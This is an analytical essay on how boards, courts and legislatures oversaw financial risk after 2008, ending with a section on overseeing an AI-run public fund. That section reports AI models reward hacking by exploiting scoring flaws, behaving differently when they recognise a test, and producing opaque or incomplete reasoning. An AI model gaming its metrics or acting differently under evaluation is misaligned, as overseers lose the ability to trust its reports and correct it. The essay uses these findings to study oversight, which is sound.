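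Gentile and Christensen, whose law firm represented Citigroup, defend the result. In their reading, Chandler accepted that a claim for failing to oversee business risk was possible but made it almost impossible to win. They think a board might still be liable if it never considered a risk so obvious that only bad faith could explain the omission. Otherwise, they think directors who set up an honest monitoring system and were still caught by surprise may deserve blame but not liability.

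The best argument against holding directors liable for bad outcomes is that boards would refuse many projects that are profitable on average. Suppose a project has a 90 percent chance of earning a company $100 million and a 10 percent chance of losing $500 million. On average it gains $40 million (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500), and shareholders with many other investments would want it. But a director who might have to repay part of the loss, and who would get almost none of the gain, would vote against it.

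The argument is weaker at a bank because creditors or taxpayers may bear part of the loss. The legal scholars John Armour and Jeffrey Gordon argued in 2014 for stricter liability at banks whose failure would harm the whole economy.

Courts could also require more of boards without judging risk themselves. A judge can ask whether the directors ever requested a list of the bank's largest positions without deciding whether $43 billion of super-senior tranches was too much. That is a question about process, which judges already examine. Citigroup's board would have failed this test if no director had requested the list, but a board that received the list and believed the AAA ratings would still have passed.

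### Rulings since 2019

Delaware's courts have since let more oversight suits proceed, mostly where people died or somebody broke the law. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court revived a suit against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for discussing it, although the company sold little besides ice cream. The court held that directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor risks that are central to the business. In 2021 the Court of Chancery applied that duty to Boeing's board, which had no committee responsible for aircraft safety before two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

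Credit risk is as central to a bank as the risk of listeria is to an ice cream maker. But the Citigroup suit would probably have failed even under *Marchand*, because Citigroup had a risk committee that met nearly every month.

In January 2023 the Court of Chancery ruled in a case against a former McDonald's executive that officers, as well as directors, owe a duty of oversight, at least within their own area. A bank's chief risk officer who knowingly failed to pass on a serious warning could therefore be liable. But many of the failures to escalate problems at Credit Suisse would look more like poor judgment than bad faith. In March the court dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors, who had responded when they learned about sexual harassment at the company.

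Business risk remains a weak basis for a suit. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company that hackers had used to reach thousands of its customers. The full board had allegedly gone more than two years without discussing cybersecurity. The judge thought the oversight was poor, but he found no violation of law and no bad faith. In September 2025, by contrast, the court allowed a claim to proceed in *Brewer v. Turner*. The claim was that directors of Regions, an Alabama bank, had let it keep charging certain overdraft fees after learning that the fees were probably illegal.

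Blue Bell's shareholders built their case from board minutes, which they obtained using a right to inspect company records. Delaware narrowed this right in 2025, so shareholders now usually get minutes and board papers but not e-mails. This makes it harder to show that someone below the board knew about a danger and that a director heard of it informally.

### The FDIC's suit over Silicon Valley Bank

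When an insured bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) takes over its legal claims, including any against its directors. In January 2025 the FDIC sued six former officers and eleven former directors of Silicon Valley Bank. It alleges that they put too much money into long-term securities, removed hedges against rising interest rates, and let the bank pay its parent company a $294 million dividend a few months before the bank failed.

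The FDIC has two advantages over Citigroup's shareholders. It owns the claim, so it does not have to persuade a court that the board is unfit to decide whether to sue. Federal law also lets it recover for gross negligence regardless of state law, and for ordinary negligence where state law allows it. In 2011 a federal court in Illinois declined to follow Allen in the FDIC's suit over the failed Wheatland Bank.

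Even under a gross negligence standard, the directors of Silicon Valley Bank have a serious defence, because many banks bought long-term bonds when rates were low, and the speed of the run in March 2023 also surprised regulators. Removing the hedges is harder to defend, because someone had to decide to give up protection the bank already had.

### Named managers in the United Kingdom

After the crisis, a British parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped responsibility by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The Senior Managers Regime, which took effect for banks in March 2016, requires a bank to give each senior executive a written statement of responsibilities. The people who chair the board and its main committees also need one, but other outside directors do not. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban the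 manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it.

| | Delaware shareholder suit | FDIC suit | UK Senior Managers Regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who brings the case | Shareholders, for the company | The FDIC, for the failed bank | Regulators |
| What they must show | Bad faith, if the charter excuses carelessness | At least gross negligence, or less under some state laws | A breach in the manager's area and no reasonable steps to prevent it |
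| Does honest ignorance help? | Usually | Not if it was grossly negligent | Only if the manager took reasonable steps |

Under the British test, a manager must do what a competent person in the job would have done, so sincerely believing an expert is not a defence. In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB Bank, £81,620. TSB had moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, and many could not use their accounts for weeks. Abarca had relied on the supplier's assurances that it was ready, without making sure that TSB checked them properly. In Delaware, a charter clause or honest reliance on an expert might well have protected him from paying damages.

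Like the American rules, the British regime rarely holds anyone liable for taking a risk that turned out badly. A manager is liable only if the bank broke a regulatory requirement and regulators can prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but dropped the idea before the regime began.

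## Investigations by legislatures after the crisis

A lawsuit decides who must pay for a loss, and it can end before anyone testifies, as the Citigroup suit mostly did. Legislatures investigate for other reasons. They may want to monitor a programme while it is still spending money, which requires current figures; to catch the people who cheat it, which requires detectives and prosecutors; or to explain a past failure, which requires old documents, witnesses and some idea of what would have happened otherwise.

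After the 2008 crisis, the US Congress set up separate bodies to oversee the financial rescue and to investigate the crisis. The Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), which became law on 3 October 2008, let the Treasury spend up to $700 billion on stabilising the financial system. The Treasury's first draft was three pages long and provided for no oversight. *Sound and Fury, Confused Alarms, and Oversight* (Ruby, 2010) describes how Congress added four overseers within two weeks, including the Congressional Oversight Panel and a Special Inspector General, known as SIGTARP. Congress created the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in May 2009.

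| | Congressional Oversight Panel | SIGTARP | Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Watch the programme | Police fraud in it | Explain the crisis |
| Statute | Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008, section 125 | Same act, section 121 | Fraud Enforcement and Recovery Act of 2009, section 5 |
| Members | Five, chosen by congressional leaders | One inspector general, nominated by the president | Ten from outside Congress, six chosen by Democratic leaders and four by Republicans |
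| Budget | $10.7 million in total | $50 million to start, later about $40 million a year at its height | About $10 million in total |
| Staff | 46 over its life | Well over 100 at its height | Several dozen |
| Subpoena power | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lifespan | 2008 to April 2011 | 2008 to 2024 | 2009 to February 2011 |

The panel's cost and staff figures come from its final report, Congressional Oversight Panel (2011). The budgets and staff numbers for the other two are commonly reported figures. Under *12 USC 5233*, federal agencies had to give the panel any information its chair requested, but the section set no penalty for refusing.

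The panel and SIGTARP could examine only TARP. In July 2009 SIGTARP's first head, Neil Barofsky, calculated that the government had already used $4.7 trillion to stabilise the financial system, much of it through the Federal Reserve. TARP's ceiling was about 15 percent of that. Ruby, a former intern at the panel, wanted Congress to extend both bodies' mandates to the rest of this support.

### What the Treasury got for $254 billion

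The Treasury had planned to buy bad mortgage assets, but within days of the vote it decided to invest in the banks instead. In return it received preferred stock, which pays a fixed dividend before ordinary shareholders receive theirs, and warrants, which are rights to buy ordinary shares at a set price. Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary, said there was no reason to expect the programme to cost taxpayers anything. In December he put the value of the preferred stock "at or near par", or about $100 for every $100 invested.

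The panel's five members could not check this themselves, because nobody traded these securities and so they had no market price. According to the Congressional Oversight Panel's *Valuing Treasury's Acquisitions* (2009), the panel first appointed three advisers to design a study: a former New York City finance official and two finance professors, William Goetzmann and Deborah Lucas. After a competitive tender, the advisers recommended the valuation firm Duff & Phelps. In *TARP Accountability and Oversight*, the panel's deputy chair, Silvers (2009), told Congress that the panel had looked for a firm with minimal conflicts of interest.

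On 17 December the panel asked the Treasury for any unpublished information relevant to the investments' value. The Treasury declined a week later, saying it was worried about how such a new body would protect confidential documents, and eventually produced only a few. The valuers therefore used public data. The panel thought this was unlikely to matter, because the companies had to disclose material information to investors by law. That was optimistic, given how far Citigroup had understated its subprime exposure a year earlier. But any hidden losses would have made the Treasury's purchases worth even less than the valuers estimated.

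Duff & Phelps valued each security in three ways. The first method estimated the future payments and discounted them at the yields investors were demanding for similar risks. The second adjusted the payments for the chance that the company would fail before making them, which the firm inferred from credit default swap prices. The third treated the stock like an option on the company's assets, so the stock's value depended on how much those assets might fluctuate. The firm then looked for a range where the three results converged. Agreement among them was reassuring but not conclusive, because all three methods relied on market prices from the same few weeks of panic.

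A simplified version of the first method shows where the shortfall came from. The preferred stock in the main programme paid 5 percent a year for five years and 9 percent afterwards. If investors demand a return of r, and the bank never buys the stock back, $100 of it is worth

5 ÷ (1 + r) + … + 5 ÷ (1 + r)<sup>5</sup> + (9 ÷ r) ÷ (1 + r)<sup>5</sup>.

This comes to $97 for a bank safe enough that investors want an 8 percent return, and $61 for a riskier bank where they want 12 percent. The Treasury offered every bank in the main programme the same terms, and it used similar terms for AIG and for Citigroup's second rescue, so the weakest companies got the largest subsidies. The table shows seven of the ten deals that Duff & Phelps valued, and the values include the warrants.

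| Company | Treasury paid ($ billion) | Estimated value ($ billion) | Value per $100 paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo | 25.0 | 23.2 | $93 |
| JPMorgan Chase | 25.0 | 20.6 | $82 |
| Goldman Sachs | 10.0 | 7.5 | $75 |
| Citigroup, October 2008 | 25.0 | 15.5 | $62 |
| Morgan Stanley | 10.0 | 5.8 | $58 |
| Citigroup, November 2008 | 20.0 | 10.0 | $50 |
| AIG | 40.0 | 14.8 | $37 |
| All ten deals | 184.2 | 121.7 | $66 |

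The panel estimated that the Treasury had paid $254 billion for securities worth $176 billion. About $15 billion of the $78 billion difference comes from the panel's assumption that 311 smaller deals had the same shortfall as the large ones in the main programme.

The valuers also applied their methods to private investments from the same autumn. Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, got securities worth $110 for every $100 it put into Goldman Sachs, and the Japanese bank Mitsubishi got $91 for every $100 it put into Morgan Stanley. The valuers did not treat these deals as directly comparable to the Treasury's, but the results suggest that the methods were not biased towards finding that an investor had overpaid.

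### The Treasury's reply

Paulson had left office by the time the panel published its report in February 2009. The Philadelphia television station 6abc quoted a Treasury spokesman who did not dispute the figures but said the department's efforts had "prevented a systemwide collapse". Neel Kashkari, who ran the programme under both administrations, had argued the previous December that the Treasury was not a day trader and that taxpayers would earn a return over time.

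This defends the decision to spend the money, but Paulson had claimed that the Treasury was getting full value, and the valuation contradicted him. The Congressional Budget Office had also found, in January, that the securities were worth less than the Treasury had paid. The panel left open whether the subsidy was worthwhile, and its chair, Elizabeth Warren, accepted that there could be good policy reasons for one.

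Kashkari's argument looks better with hindsight. The Treasury got back more from the banks than it had put in, and HousingWire's *COP and Treasury spar over TARP's final verdict* reports that the Congressional Budget Office cut its estimate of TARP's total cost from $356 billion to $25 billion. Prices in a panic may well have been too low, but a later profit does not show that the original price was fair. Bank securities recovered partly because the government had made clear it would not let the largest banks fail, and taxpayers carried that risk without charging for it.

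The valuation was itself a proxy, since the panel's members could not have reproduced it, but it was a better proxy than the AAA rating on the Australian councils' notes. The company being valued had not paid for it, two professors could question its methods, and the panel published all of Duff & Phelps' *Valuation Report* (2009), about 700 pages, on its website, where anyone could look for mistakes.

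The panel used the approach again that summer, when banks began repaying the Treasury and buying back their warrants. The Congressional Oversight Panel (2009) estimated that the Treasury had sold warrants for only 66 percent of their value. Robert Merton, the former LTCM partner, was one of the three academics who reviewed this estimate. The panel later claimed that its pressure had helped raise the prices the Treasury got. SIGTARP's *Testimony Before the House Committee on Financial Services* (2010) explains that the inspector general audited the Treasury's procedures for the same sales and left the valuation methods to the panel.

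The Treasury did not require the banks to report how they used the money, and outside valuers could not supply the missing information. The panel therefore concluded in its final report that the public would never know what the banks did with the money. When the panel compared lending at individual banks, it found no correlation between receiving capital and making new loans.

### SIGTARP's $11.4 billion

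SIGTARP investigated people who lied to get TARP money or stole from its programmes. One of its first large cases concerned Colonial Bank, an Alabama lender that applied for about $550 million of TARP money in 2008. Lee Farkas, who ran a mortgage company, had sold loans to Colonial that were worthless or already belonged to someone else. SIGTARP helped uncover the fraud before the Treasury paid anything, and Farkas received a 30-year sentence.

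SIGTARP's *Letter from the Special Inspector General*, which covers the last three months of 2023, gives running totals of 476 defendants prosecuted, 328 sentenced to prison and more than $11.4 billion recovered. SIGTARP counts 75 bankers among those sent to prison. The office closed in 2024.

The prison sentences are a poor measure of accountability for the crisis. No chief executive of a major Wall Street bank went to prison over it, and many defendants had nothing to do with the banks' failures. For example, SIGTARP uncovered scams that cheated 31,000 homeowners seeking help with their mortgages, and courts convicted 121 of the scammers.

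SIGTARP's recovery figures are harder to interpret. National Mortgage Professional's *SIGTARP Recovers $1.58 Billion to Date* (2015) gives the total after more than six years of work, so about 86 percent of the final sum came later. Annual recoveries also varied widely, with $900 million in 2019 and $157 million in 2020. SIGTARP usually worked with the Justice Department and other agencies. If three agencies help win a $300 million settlement and each reports the full amount, their reports add up to $900 million. The recoveries also include money for other victims, so the total is not the amount returned to TARP.

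SIGTARP claimed a return of 30 times its cost, which implies that it had spent about $370 million to recover $11 billion. But its return should include only money that nobody would have recovered without it. If other agencies would have recovered $10 billion of the $11 billion anyway, the return falls from 30 times its cost to less than three. However, recoveries leave out money that thieves never got, such as Colonial's $550 million, and any fraud that the threat of prison prevented.

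### A commission that split by party

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission had to cover 22 listed topics and the failure of each major firm that collapsed. According to Accounting Today's *Commission Reports on Financial Crisis Causes*, the commission interviewed more than 700 witnesses, held 19 days of hearings and reviewed millions of pages. Its report was due by December 2010 and came out in January 2011.

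The majority at the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that the crisis was avoidable. They blamed heavy borrowing, weak regulation and "dramatic breakdowns in corporate governance". ThinkAdvisor's *Crisis 2008 Democrats vs Republicans* (2011) quotes one of their examples, that AIG's senior managers did not know the terms and risks of $79 billion of derivatives tied to mortgage securities. By contrast, in a passage reproduced by Courthouse News, the majority faulted regulators for too often lacking the political will and the fortitude to challenge the institutions they oversaw.

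All four Republican appointees dissented, in two statements. In *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas listed ten essential causes, including a worldwide credit bubble, a housing bubble and large bets by banks. They objected that the majority had treated almost everything that went wrong as a cause. They also pointed out that European countries with different rules had housing bubbles and bank failures too, which makes American deregulation a less convincing explanation.

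Peter Wallison, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research organisation, blamed the crisis on government housing policy. He argued that this policy had filled the financial system with some 27 million risky mortgages, about half the national total, and that the crisis would not have happened without it. In *The Crisis Commission's Failure* (RealClearMarkets, 2011), he complained that his colleagues had produced only a narrative. The majority replied that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed mortgage companies central to his theory, had followed Wall Street into risky mortgages rather than led it.

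PBS's *Financial Crisis Commission Strikes Some Common Ground* notes that the majority and the three dissenters agreed about much of what had happened, including the reckless lending. Their split therefore does not show that a political body cannot investigate a technical failure. They disagreed about how much each cause mattered. Documents can show when a chief executive heard about a dangerous position, but no witness can testify to what house prices would have done under a different housing policy. Where the evidence could not settle a question, members could fall back on what they already believed about markets and government. Party does not fully explain the disagreement, since Wallison's three Republican colleagues also rejected his theory.

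Members also had a political stake in the commission's findings. Congress had already passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, with little Republican support. A finding that weak regulation had caused the crisis would justify the act, and Wallison's theory would undermine it. The commission reported six months after the act passed, too late to shape it, but its interviews are still among the best evidence of what bankers knew.

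### The British inquiry into HBOS

The UK Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards began in July 2012, after traders were caught rigging the LIBOR interest rate. Andrew Tyrie, a Conservative MP, chaired the commission, whose ten members came from both houses and several parties. One of its inquiries concerned HBOS, a large mortgage and business lender that Lloyds had agreed to take over in September 2008 to prevent its collapse.

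Former HBOS executives blamed the collapse mainly on the closure of the markets where the bank borrowed. The commission tested this explanation against the bank's later losses on its loans. The corporate lending division alone lost about £25 billion between 2008 and 2011, roughly a fifth of its loans. The commission concluded in April 2013 that HBOS would have become insolvent even if it had been able to keep borrowing. Even without being able to value a CDO tranche, an experienced banker could have recognised the danger of lending too much to property developers.

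The commission found that HBOS's outside directors lacked the banking experience to identify many of its main risks, and called the board "a model of self-delusion". It also criticised the regulator for concentrating on the bank's capital models and giving too little attention to the quality of its loans. It held the former chairman, Lord Stevenson, and two former chief executives, James Crosby and Andy Hornby, chiefly responsible. Crosby gave up his knighthood and part of his pension. Regulators closed their investigation of HBOS's former managers in 2022 without acting against any of the three.

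The British commission had more effect on the law. It published its final report in June 2013, and by December Parliament had passed an act that provided for the Senior Managers Regime and made it a crime to cause a bank's failure through a reckless decision. Ruby had argued in 2010 that Congress should investigate the crisis through a committee of its own members, because they could turn their findings into legislation. The commission's members sat in Parliament, so they could propose amendments and vote for them. The timing also helped, because a banking bill was already before Parliament.

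### The Swiss inquiry into Credit Suisse

The Swiss parliament set up a commission of inquiry in June 2023, less than three months after the government arranged for UBS to take over Credit Suisse. Its 14 members, seven from each chamber, could see confidential papers from the government, the central bank and the regulator, FINMA. They examined how the authorities had acted rather than how managers had run the bank.

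The commission reported in December 2024 that Credit Suisse's board and managers were responsible for the collapse, and that the authorities had prevented a global financial crisis in March 2023. But it criticised FINMA for granting the bank relief from capital rules in 2017. The relief let Credit Suisse's parent company calculate its capital as if it did not have to write down some of its subsidiaries. Without this relief, the company would have fallen short of its requirements well before the collapse. FINMA's decision therefore made the published capital ratio a less reliable proxy for anyone who used it.

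The inquiry also found that in the autumn of 2022, while customers were withdrawing large sums, the finance minister, Ueli Maurer, told his cabinet colleagues too little about the bank's condition. In June 2025 the government proposed requiring UBS to back its foreign subsidiaries fully with capital.

### Access, speed and expertise

| Inquiry | Access | Speed | Expertise | Effect on law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
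| US oversight panel | Mostly public data | Valuation in about two months | Outside valuers and academics | No major law |
| SIGTARP | Subpoenas and criminal investigation | Often years per case | Auditors and investigators | Enforced existing law |
| US inquiry commission | Subpoenas and over 700 witnesses | 28 months after Lehman's failure | Mixed membership and a research staff | Reported after the main law |
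| UK commission on HBOS | Company papers and public testimony | Four and a half years after the rescue | Politicians, with barristers to question witnesses | New act within months |
| Swiss inquiry | Secret government papers | 21 months after the takeover | Politicians, with outside experts | Government proposals |

The Congressional Oversight Panel had the weakest access of the investigating bodies but was the fastest, because it used public data when the Treasury refused its request. TARP was still spending money, so an approximate valuation in February 2009 was more useful than an exact one two years later. Although the panel took only two months, it published the valuation three weeks after Congress voted in January to release the second half of TARP's money, too late to inform that vote.

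Better access can also make findings harder to check. Swiss law keeps the inquiry's files closed for 50 years, so readers cannot check its conclusions about FINMA against the papers, although they can rework Duff & Phelps's calculations. Secrecy may have made the evidence more candid, since officials speak less freely about a bank run when they expect their testimony to be published. A legislature could make such findings easier to check by letting a few outside specialists examine the confidential papers and publish their disagreements.

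## How far the cases apply to a public fund run by AI

Investigators of the financial crisis could question the people who made the decisions, or at least read their e-mails. In an AI-run fund, a system chooses the investments and staff cannot check each choice. That would make oversight harder in some ways and easier in others, so we cannot assume that the lessons of the cases from 1994 to 2021 apply.

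### What funds let AI decide today

Norway's $2.1 trillion oil fund, the world's largest sovereign wealth fund, uses AI mainly to gather information for its staff. Geo News' *Norway wealth fund moves towards some AI-driven decisions* (2026) reports that about half of the fund's 700 employees write their own tools with Claude, Anthropic's language model. The fund does not let these tools make investment decisions, because they still make errors. The one exception is the timing of trades, where AI analysis lowers transaction costs.

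AI also screens companies after the fund buys their shares. According to cash.ch's *Norwegens Staatsfonds setzt auf KI zur Früherkennung von Investmentrisiken*, the AI flags possible links to forced labour, corruption or fraud within 24 hours, and staff check the information before acting on it. Stian Kirkeberg, the fund's head of machine learning, expects that AI agents will eventually make some decisions while people "just monitor" them.

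The American hedge fund firm Bridgewater Associates uses AI to make investment decisions in its AIA Macro fund, which manages more than $4.5 billion of the firm's $102 billion, according to KSL's *Bridgewater's flagship macro fund posts double-digit gains this year, sources say*. Greg Jensen, one of the firm's chief investment officers, describes an arrangement in which AI leads and people keep control, according to finanzen.ch's *Schafft KI bessere Investment-Entscheidungen bei Aktien?* (2026).

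Unnamed sources put the AI fund's return at 13.2 percent a year since its launch in late 2023. In the first nine months of 2026 it gained 16.4 percent, while Bridgewater's flagship fund gained 18.4 percent. Such a short record, like LTCM's early returns, is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters.

Norway's parliament oversees a fund run by people, and Bridgewater's AI fund is accountable to private clients. Neither case shows how a legislature would handle overseeing an AI-run fund, so any forecast has to be based on cases that differ from that situation.

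### The argument from past failures

A pessimist could reason from those cases like this:

1. Overseers who did not understand a portfolio relied on proxies, such as ratings, model outputs and profit records.
2. The proxies failed when losses were largest.
3. A legislature would understand an AI-run fund even less, and would rely on the same proxies.
4. It should therefore expect the same failure.

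The cases support the claim that overseers relied on proxies. But a better proxy would not have helped some of them, such as the French mayors who wanted a low interest rate until the election, because they could have examined the risk itself and preferred not to.

The claim that proxies fail when losses are largest is harder to support, because these cases are famous for their losses. Suppose 1,000 institutions relied on ratings and value at risk, and 20 of them suffered a disaster. A study of those 20 would find a failed proxy every time, although the other 980 relied on the same proxies and avoided one. Some proxies were also reliable in the crisis itself. AAA-rated American mortgage securities eventually lost little, even though CDOs with the same rating collapsed.

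The pessimist can reply that if a proxy determines which investments are acceptable, a manager with many to choose from will tend to end up with ones whose risks the proxy misses. ABN Amro did this deliberately with its CPDO. An AI system could do it without anybody intending it, just by searching for the best results.

Suppose a system compares 10,000 strategies. One in a hundred beats the market by three percentage points a year but has a 5 percent chance of ruin each year. After ten years, about 60 of those 100 dangerous strategies will not have failed. If few ordinary strategies beat the market by as much, a system that fills its portfolio with the 50 best performers will choose mostly dangerous ones.

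### Norway's losses in 2008

Norway's fund is a useful comparison because its overseers coped with a large loss and the failure of one of its proxies. The fund lost 633 billion kroner in 2008, according to newsinenglish.no, or about 23 percent by the commonly reported figure. It was raising its share of equities from 40 to 60 percent, as politicians had agreed in 2007, so it kept buying as prices fell.

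Most of the loss came from the fund's benchmark, the list of investments that the finance ministry sets and the fund largely follows. *Innstilling fra finanskomiteen om forvaltning av Statens pensjonsfond i 2008*, a report by the finance committee of Norway's parliament, puts the benchmark at nearly 7,700 companies and more than 10,000 bonds. Norges Bank may depart from the benchmark to try to earn more, which is called active management. In 2008 the fund's return was commonly reported as 3.4 percentage points below the benchmark's.

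The ministry had used a model to limit active management, capping expected relative volatility at 1.5 percent. At that level, the gap between the fund's return and its benchmark's should stay within 1.5 points in two years out of three. If the gap follows a bell curve, a shortfall of at least 3.4 points should happen about once in 85 years, even if the bank uses the whole limit. The ministry knew that the measure was imperfect. Its budget for 2006, quoted in Stortinget's *Innstilling fra finanskomiteen om forvaltning av Statens pensjonsfond i 2009*, named bonds trading far below face value as one of the measure's weak spots.

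In August 2009 Norway's Ministry of Finance appointed three finance professors to review the active management of the Government Pension Fund (*A broad evaluation of active management of the Norwegian Government Pension Fund*, 2009). One was William Goetzmann, who had just advised the American oversight panel on valuing the bank rescue. The professors analysed monthly returns from January 1998 to September 2009.

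In *Evaluation of Active Management of the Norwegian Government Pension Fund*, Ang, Goetzmann and Schaefer attributed 99.1 percent of the variance of the Norwegian fund's returns (a measure of how much they fluctuated) to the benchmark and 0.9 percent to active management. Active management had added an average of 0.02 percent a month, too little to distinguish from luck.

About 70 percent of this small active return came from exposure to a few well-known sources of risk. The fund held investments that do badly when markets become volatile or when buyers disappear. Owning them is like selling insurance: it brings small gains most of the time and occasionally a large loss.

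The professors then estimated these exposures using only data from before the worst losses. When they added how each source of risk had performed in the crisis, their model reproduced much of the shortfall. They concluded that if the owner had known about the exposures and their past falls, the losses "would not have been surprising". The professors had some benefit of hindsight, since they chose in 2009 which risks to include, but all of those risks were already known from research, so this risk could have been checked. The ministry accepted that the risk in the active bond portfolio had not been adequately identified or communicated, which left parliament uninformed about that part of the fund.

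### How the Norwegian parliament responded

Every party on the finance committee except the Progress Party backed the long-term strategy in 2009. The Progress Party wanted to cut shares to 40 percent of the fund once markets had recovered, and complained that managers had received large bonuses in a year of record losses. The fund returned 25.6 percent in 2009 and regained most of what it had lost. In the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Report on the management of the Government Pension Fund in 2009* (2010), the minister attributed the recovery to the fund's adherence to the strategy.

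In May 2010 the committee questioned the finance minister, the central bank governor and the head of the fund in an open hearing. The government kept active management but proposed to lower the limit from 1.5 to 1 percent, with room to exceed it in exceptional circumstances. It also planned to stop Norges Bank from borrowing to buy more risky assets, add limits on risks that the volatility measure did not capture, and require reports on the exposures the professors had identified. Norway has since repeated the exercise, and Columbia Business School (2014) describes a review every four years as mandatory.

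Norway's parliament could wait for prices to recover because the fund had no obligations that forced it to sell, whereas LTCM and Orange County had lenders who wanted their money back. The faulty risk measure also governed only a small part of the Norwegian fund's risk, so its failure did not ruin the fund. At UBS, a similar error hid $50 billion of securities.

Norway was also lucky that markets recovered within a year, and its strategy may face a harder test. Digi.no's *Tangen* reports that in August 2026 the fund's chief executive, Nicolai Tangen, told an audience to prepare for a steep fall or, at worst, the loss of the entire fund. Much of the fund's money is now in a few technology companies whose share prices depend on AI.

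A legislature could use AI much as Norway uses active management, by choosing a simple benchmark and letting the system depart from it slightly. Dahlquist and Ødegaard (2018), in *A Review of Norges Bank's Active Management of the Government Pension Fund*, call Norway's fund a "mega index fund". Legislators can understand nearly all the risk of such a fund without auditing its trades. But a government that hands its portfolio to an AI system probably hopes for more than 0.02 percent a month. The further the system moves from the benchmark, the more of the fund's risk comes from decisions that the legislature did not make and cannot check.

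### Testing an AI manager

A legislature could examine an AI manager in ways that it could not examine a human one, so it would not necessarily understand the AI less. Engineers can log every input the system receives and every trade it makes. They can also copy the system and run the copy on the markets of 1994 or 2008, or on many invented crises. Orange County's supervisors could only have asked Robert Citron what he would do in a crisis and trusted his answer, whereas with an AI manager they could have watched what the copy bought and how much it borrowed.

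Tests on past markets have limits, though. Ang and colleagues warn that simulated strategies often ignore trading costs and the effect of large orders on prices, and that researchers who try enough strategies will find some that worked by chance. A language model may also have learned about 2008 from its training data, so a good result on that year could come from memory. The next crisis may also be worse than any in the test. Norway's ministry calculated that in a repeat of the 1930s the fund would have lost about 3, 3 and 13 percent in successive years, which is less than it lost in 2008.

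Invented markets avoid the memory problem and allow many more trials. If a system makes 10,000 test decisions without a serious mistake, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the true rate of such mistakes is below about 3 in 10,000. But a fund that makes 1,000 decisions a day could make up to about 75 serious mistakes in a year of 250 trading days without exceeding that rate. The estimate also holds only if the system behaves the same way in live trading as in the test.

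AI developers and outside evaluators have found reasons to doubt that. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model had exploited flaws in the scoring in about 30 percent of its attempts at one set of research tasks, but in under 1 percent of its attempts at a broader set. One difference was that the model could see how the first set was scored. An AI fund manager is in a similar position if it is judged by the fund's reported return.

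Some models also recognise when they are being tested. In September 2025 OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research reported that models were less likely to act deceptively when their written reasoning mentioned a test. Anthropic's safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the same month, found that the model wrote that it might be in a test in about 13 percent of conversations in one set of automated checks. A good test result may therefore overstate how well a system behaves in ordinary use.

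Reading the system's reasoning would help if the reasoning were clear and complete. OpenAI and Apollo Research found passages in which a model's reasoning drifted into odd language that people struggled to interpret. The reasoning can also leave out what determined the model's answer, just as a trader's memo can leave out the real reason for a trade.

These findings come from earlier models doing programming tasks or acting in artificial scenarios, so the percentages do not transfer to a portfolio. Some investment systems are statistical models that turn prices into trades without written reasoning or any concept of a test. The evidence does show that a clean test record is another proxy. It is still better than a profit record, because testers can choose difficult conditions instead of waiting for them to occur.

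### When nobody inside understands

In most of the cases, somebody inside the institution understood at least part of the danger. Citron had the figure he needed to calculate Orange County's loss, and a credit analyst at Credit Suisse complained that the unit setting Archegos's margins was inadequate. Better reporting lines could have brought such knowledge to the board. An AI-run fund may have no employee who knows why the portfolio looks the way it does, and in that case direct access to the legislature would be of little use because no one would have a warning to give.

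A legislature can understand what a fund could lose without understanding why the system bought each investment. If the fund holds $100 billion of shares in one industry and their price halves, it will lose $50 billion, whatever the reason for the purchase. The pessimist's best point does not distinguish between these two kinds of understanding.

Whether anyone can check the risks of an AI-run fund depends partly on which investments the law allows. If the fund owns shares and ordinary bonds without borrowing, the size of a possible loss is fairly easy to calculate. The calculation becomes much harder if the AI can write derivatives whose payments depend on thousands of conditions. Research on rigged CDOs showed that publishing the full contract may not help if nobody can do the calculation in time.

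Even if anyone could check the fund, legislators' motives would not change. If an AI system earned enough to pay for schools and tax cuts, they would have the same reason as Orange County's supervisors to avoid awkward questions, and a run of high profits would make those questions look unnecessary.

The historical failures are a good guide to a fund that borrows, buys complicated contracts and keeps its overseers happy with profits, but a poor guide to one that stays close to a simple benchmark without debt. A country could have an AI manage either kind of fund, although a system that searches harder for returns will also find more ways around a badly chosen limit.

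### A fund that owns most of the capital

All the institutions in these cases were small compared with their markets. Even Norway's fund owned only about 1 percent of the world's listed companies at the end of 2009, and Ang and colleagues already warned that its major decisions were likely to move prices against it. A successful AI-run fund could grow much larger. If it came to own most of a country's capital, it would lose several protections that smaller funds have.

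Market prices would become less informative. Suppose the fund owns 600 million of a company's 1 billion shares, which trade at $100. It buys another 10 million, and the price rises to $105. The fund has spent about $1 billion and can now report a $3 billion gain on the shares it already owned, although the company is no more productive. An overseer who looks at the profit record would conclude that the purchase was an excellent investment.

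The legislature would also have trouble finding a benchmark. The Norwegian review worked because the professors could compare the fund with a market that other investors had priced. When one fund owns most of the market, its choices largely determine the index, so comparing the fund with the index shows little about whether those choices were good.

The fund could sell its holdings only slowly. If 0.3 percent of a company's shares change hands each day and the fund can sell a tenth of that volume without pushing the price down, it sells 0.03 percent of the company a day. Selling a tenth of a 60 percent stake would take 200 trading days. The fund also could not count on a larger institution to rescue it. LTCM's creditors could save it because they had far more capital than it did. A central bank can create money to keep payments going, but it cannot make up for years of investment in the wrong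 factories.

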